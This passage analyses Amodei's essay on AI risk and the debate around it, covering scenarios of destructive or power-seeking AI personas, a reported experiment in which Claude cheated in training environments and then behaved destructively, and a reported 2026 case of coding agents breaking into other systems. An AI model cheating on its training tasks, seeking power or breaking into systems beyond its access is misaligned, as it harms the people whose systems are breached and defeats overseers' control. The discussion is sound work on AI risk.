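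He then offers a "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimistic view. AI models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and a capable model with behaviour of both kinds could be catastrophic. A model might copy the rebellious AIs of science fiction, or conclude that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals. It might decide it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. It might also have a power-hungry personality, like someone who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than achieving the mastermind's goals.

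Amodei concedes that most of these examples aren't exactly power-seeking. His argument therefore supports the worry about catastrophe better than it supports the prediction of power-seeking, though an AI that set out to defeat everyone else would presumably need a great deal of power.

Amodei's best evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's real training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, apparently concluded that it must be a bad person, and became destructive in other ways. When the researchers instead told it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments, the other destructive behaviour did not follow. This supports the view that training can select a bad character by accident, and it shows that developers can sometimes fix such a problem easily once they have found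 it. Amodei worries that there may be many more of these problems, some of which people will notice only when it is too late.

Amodei's argument differs from robustness analysis because it lists several separate ways for things to go wrong, whereas Levins wanted several models to reach one result through a shared core. Suppose, for illustration, that planning, habit and imitation each have a 10 percent chance of producing a dangerous system. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If they tend to occur together, the probability is lower. The argument can succeed even if we never learn which model of agency is right, but it depends on estimates that nobody has good evidence for.

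Amodei also argues that different AI systems may not keep each other in check. Companies use similar training methods and may build many systems from a few base models, so the same flaw could appear in most of them. This matters for the generality claim because a dangerous persona is a much greater threat in millions of copies than in a single conversation.

Readers more worried about AI thought Amodei had conceded too much. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi considered Amodei's essay good in many respects but criticised its treatment of "doomerism", Amodei's word for thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Others accused Amodei of attacking a straw man. In the forum discussion of thezvi's post, one commenter called that accusation false and cited Amodei's passage about single-minded goals.

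In another discussion of the essay, a critic argued that the usefulness of power is a well-supported fact about markets, biology and computer security, whatever personality the latest version of Claude has. The critic added that an AI that never sought power would not be capable enough to do what people want, and that somebody could easily build a stronger one that did seek it. A defender of Amodei replied that an agent can understand an incentive without acting on it. A programming agent might see that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing some software, yet write the code because training had shaped it to do so. A third, more sceptical participant objected that no real system optimizes anything, so the success of utility theory in economics is no reason to apply it everywhere.

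The defender was right that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power is useful, and most work that people give to AI agents doesn't require them to take over anything. But an agent shaped to write code may meet a task that its usual methods can't solve, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and a strong habit of persisting can then lead it to break into other systems. The defender conceded that people, too, rely on trained judgement for most of their work but could not have reached the Moon without planning backwards from the goal.

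The critic's claim about competition doesn't depend on how any particular AI thinks. It resembles Omohundro's argument that agents of every design will come to look like rational maximizers, except that the cause is selection among systems instead of self-improvement. The critic's claim holds only if seeking power makes a system more successful overall. It might in a market with little oversight, but a company may soon have trouble selling its agents if they break into customers' computers.
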